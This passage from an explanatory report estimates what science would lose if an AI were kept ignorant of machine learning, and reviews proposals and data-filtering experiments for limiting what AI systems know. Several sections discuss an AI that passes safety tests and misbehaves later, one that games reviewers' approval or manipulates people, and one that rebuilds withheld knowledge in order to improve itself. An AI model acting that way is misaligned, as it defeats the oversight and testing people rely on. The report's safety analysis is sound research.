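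The loss would probably be largest in protein structure prediction and long simulations of many atoms, and small for simple fluid flows. The published gaps give only a rough estimate of its size. They may overstate the loss, because more computing or better conventional methods could recover part of it, but they also miss part of it, because some of the baselines already contain learned components. Developers probably could not keep a capable system ignorant of machine learning anyway, because the field builds on the same statistics and calculus as the rest of science.

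### Who has proposed limiting an AI's knowledge

Several researchers have proposed keeping an AI ignorant of particular subjects, but rarely of machine learning. The clearest exception is the online essay *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, which recommends leaving out machine learning preprints and the main forums for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The essay addresses deception, not self-improvement. An AI that planned to pass its safety tests and misbehave later would need to know that it is in training, how training changes it and how its overseers test it. According to the essay, an AI almost certainly could not work this out from scratch, and leaving out the preprints and forums would remove roughly 80% of the relevant text.

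An entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that would understand materials and technology but have only crude models of human minds, and perhaps of its own. One aim is to make self-improvement harder, which is also the purpose of a system without machine learning knowledge. But the restriction applies to knowledge of minds and does not single out machine learning.

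Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI whose behaviour is restricted instead of its knowledge. People would build it from algorithms they understand, watch it constantly and not let it modify itself. It would give up any gains from self-improvement, but it could still use deep learning. The entry's example is an AI that solves protein folding with algorithms similar to deep learning.

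Other proposals withhold knowledge of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system. A design that looks good to reviewers probably is good if the AI has no model of human judgement, but an AI with such a model may produce a design that is only good at winning approval. An AI that models people well is also better equipped to manipulate them. For similar reasons, a 2020 proposal called STEM AI would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Neither proposal excludes knowledge of machine learning. A model trained under STEM AI could therefore still build other models that reason about everything else, and withholding knowledge of machine learning would reduce that risk.

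*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposes compressing an AI into a learner that contains as little information as possible, then teaching it only what one specialty requires, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft. These specialists might know nothing about machine learning, but the compressed learner must be able to improve itself, which a system without machine learning knowledge is supposed to be unable to do. *AI Scientists* (Bengio) restricts an AI's behavior rather than its knowledge, proposing a system that suggests scientific theories but has no goals and takes no actions.

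### Experiments with filtered training data

The most direct way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to remove the subject from its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training text.

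Models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) learned little about weapons-related biology from the remaining training data, and their unrelated abilities did not measurably decline. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A system kept ignorant of machine learning would therefore also need restricted access to the scientific literature, which would itself be a drawback.

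Filtering has since become more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, or word fragments, instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, this made training about 7,000 times less efficient in the unwanted subject, and it harmed other abilities less than removing documents did. *DETER* (2026) uses the excluded text to make a subject harder to relearn than filtering alone does. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that robustly limiting a model's knowledge of harmful subjects is difficult, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such methods may suppress a behaviour while the underlying knowledge remains.

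These experiments did not target machine learning. Neither did *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic filtered text about weapons of mass destruction out of a model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a test of such knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. But they suggest that developers could also filter out AI research papers that describe how an AI might deceive or sabotage, which would cover only a small part of the field.

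*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to removing machine learning knowledge. It tested whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI makes the model misbehave. The researchers used a blocklist to remove 9.3% of the training data, including general discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines. The model trained on the filtered data chose the harmful option in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. Its average score on seven benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.48. This suggests that removing a lot of text on topics close to machine learning need not harm general ability much, but the researchers deliberately kept basic knowledge of AI in the data, and none of the benchmarks tested scientific research.

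*On excluding dangerous information from training* argues that a model loses little from exclusion when the information is narrow and self-contained. Much of biology meets this condition better than machine learning does. Drexler points out that an AI cannot infer vocabulary or most of the content of the biosciences, while a general learner will probably retain knowledge that belongs to mathematics, statistics and computer science. A model that has never read about a virus cannot deduce which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, but one that knows statistics and calculus might reinvent the neural network. The success of filtering in biology is therefore weak evidence that it would work for machine learning.

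### From performance gap to lost capability

If the system did remain ignorant of machine learning, the simplest estimate of its loss would be the measured gap between learned models and the best conventional method. It could lose about 47 points of GDT_TS in protein structure prediction and at least half a day of lead time in weather forecasting.

The system might not lose that much, because it would be a neural network and could memorise facts about proteins, as general language models apparently do. It would lose even less if it were given finished models such as AlphaFold 3 as tools.

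Conventional methods might also have improved if researchers had kept working on them. Most of the protein field switched to AlphaFold 2 after 2020, so nobody knows what another six years of work on energy functions would have achieved. A capable AI system could take up that work, much as coding agents have translated an ocean model to run on GPUs. In fluid simulation, better conventional solvers have already eliminated many of deep learning's reported gains. Neglect cannot explain the whole gap in protein structure prediction, though, because progress at CASP had largely stopped well before deep learning arrived.

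More machines can make up for a slow method when the work divides into separate tasks. For example, the compound library that would take free energy perturbation 525 years on one machine would take a year on 525 machines. A long simulation, however, has to run its time steps one after another, and adding machines shortens each step only up to a point. More computing power also does not by itself correct a poor energy function.

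Physics codes also supply much of the training data for learned models. A system without machine learning knowledge could produce better DFT calculations or climate simulations, and people could train networks on them. Science would then lose less than the system does. Learned models also have drawbacks. *Position* (2024), a paper on whether machine learning is good or bad for the natural sciences, argues that networks that imitate physical simulations amplify confirmation bias. An emulator learns from simulations that assume a certain theory, so its agreement with that theory is poor evidence that the theory is right.

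In other respects, the measured gaps understate deep learning's advantage over conventional methods. The runner-up at CASP14 and the official hurricane forecasters were already using neural networks, so their results do not show what conventional methods achieve alone.

Losses can also build up from one stage of a project to the next. Docking and free energy perturbation both need a protein structure. If no laboratory has determined one, a system without AlphaFold has to start from a less accurate structure, which makes its binding predictions less accurate too.

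Predictions that take little compute also change which studies are possible. In the silicon study, ten DFT simulations had been too few, and a machine learning potential made it practical to run 1,000. Comparing the two methods on a single step would show almost none of this benefit.

The size of the loss matters because other developers would not share it. A commenter on the second Arbital entry argues that deliberately inefficient AI works only if everyone coordinates to avoid more efficient alternatives, and considers such coordination hopeless unless the world becomes convinced the danger is extreme.

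### An estimate for screening materials

Suppose a research group has 100,000 machine-hours to search for a new battery material. One DFT calculation takes six minutes on one machine, and each candidate needs 50 of them to find the lowest-energy positions of its atoms. Each candidate therefore takes five hours, so the group can test 20,000 with DFT alone.

Now suppose it also has a machine learning potential that is 2,000 times faster, roughly the speedup in the silicon study. Each candidate then takes nine seconds. The group spends 2,000 hours on training and, because the potential makes mistakes, repeats the test with DFT for the most promising 1% of candidates. The number it can test is

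N = (B − C_train) / (c/s + f × c) = (100,000 − 2,000) / (0.0025 + 0.05) ≈ 1.87 million,

where B is the budget, C_train the training time, c the DFT time per candidate, s the speedup and f the share that the group checks with DFT. The table varies the assumptions.

| Speedup of the potential | Share checked with DFT | Candidates tested | Compared with DFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No potential | 100% | 20,000 | 1× |
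| 10× | 1% | 178,000 | 9× |
| 2,000× | 1% | 1.87 million | 93× |
| 18,000× | 1% | 1.95 million | 97× |
| 2,000× | 0.1% | 13.1 million | 653× |

Making the potential nine times as fast adds hardly any candidates, because the DFT checks already take up 95% of the time after training. Trusting it enough to check only one candidate in a thousand makes a much larger difference, so its accuracy can matter more here than its speed.

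Both searches run DFT on a similar number of candidates: 20,000 without the potential, and about 18,700 with it if it is 2,000 times faster than DFT and 1% of candidates go on to DFT. The potential is used to choose which candidates those are. If one candidate in 10,000 is useful, DFT alone would find about two, while the combined search would find about 130 if the potential correctly selects 70% of the useful candidates.

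A system without machine learning knowledge would do better than this comparison suggests, because it would not pick its 20,000 candidates at random. It could first use chemical rules and hand-built potentials to rule out many poor ones. The learned potential's advantage also shrinks if there are few candidates to test. With only 200,000 plausible materials, for example, it could increase the number tested at most tenfold.

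The group could also buy more computing. Testing all 1.87 million candidates with DFT would take 9.3 million machine-hours, or about 13 months on 1,000 machines instead of four days. Someone might well pay for that if the material were important.

### Where machine learning begins

The estimate treats DFT and the machine learning potential as clearly separate, but many conventional methods also fit numbers to data. Even the law of cooling needs a measured rate. Suppose a cup of coffee is 70, 50 and 30 °C warmer than the room at three moments, and cools by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.9 °C per minute at those moments. Call the temperature differences x and the cooling speeds y. To find the rate k, a researcher can start from k = 0 and repeat

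new k = k + a × Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − kxᵢ),

which reduces the squared error at each step if a is small enough. With a = 0.0001, k goes to 0.0251, 0.0294 and 0.0301, and settles at 0.0302, or about 3% per minute. This is linear regression, one of the most basic tools in science. Programmers train a neural network in much the same way, with a more flexible formula and up to billions of adjustable numbers in place of one.

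The number of fitted values does not provide a clear boundary either. For a protein of 100 amino acids, direct coupling analysis fits about two million values, one for each of the 400 combinations of two amino acids at each of the 4,950 pairs of positions. Some machine learning potentials have only thousands.

A ban on everything that learns from data would therefore remove much of the classical baseline, including AutoDock Vina, Rosetta and the hand-built potentials. It would also remove data assimilation, which HRES needs for its starting state. ECMWF's version adjusts its estimate of the atmosphere to minimise a weighted squared error, and it finds the direction of each adjustment by working backwards through the forecast model, much as neural network training works backwards through the network. Under this ban, the system would lose more than the measured gaps between deep learning and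 physics-based methods.

An AI system would lose much less if the ban covered only neural networks. In its simplest form, the atomic cluster expansion is a linear regression on a long list of terms that describe an atom's surroundings. A system that knew only regression could build such a potential and keep much of the advantage in the screening estimate. It would also have most of the ideas needed to invent a neural network.

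*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) illustrates the general difficulty with a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime. The mathematician might also have to ignore the rule that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and it is unclear how they should respond when asked for 3 × 111. An AI might also construct a substitute for the forbidden knowledge because doing so improves its other predictions. For instance, a system trying to improve a hand-built potential has good reason to add terms and fit them to more DFT data, and could arrive at a machine learning potential without having read about one.

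Yudkowsky adds that an incomplete exclusion may be good enough in practice. To improve itself, a system would need to know how to train large language models, which is a much narrower subject than machine learning. Much of that knowledge is practical results about what works at large scale, which are harder to deduce than the mathematics. Developers could try to withhold only this part and let the system fit potentials and correct weather forecasts. The system would keep most of the scientific benefit but start much closer to the knowledge its developers want it to lack.
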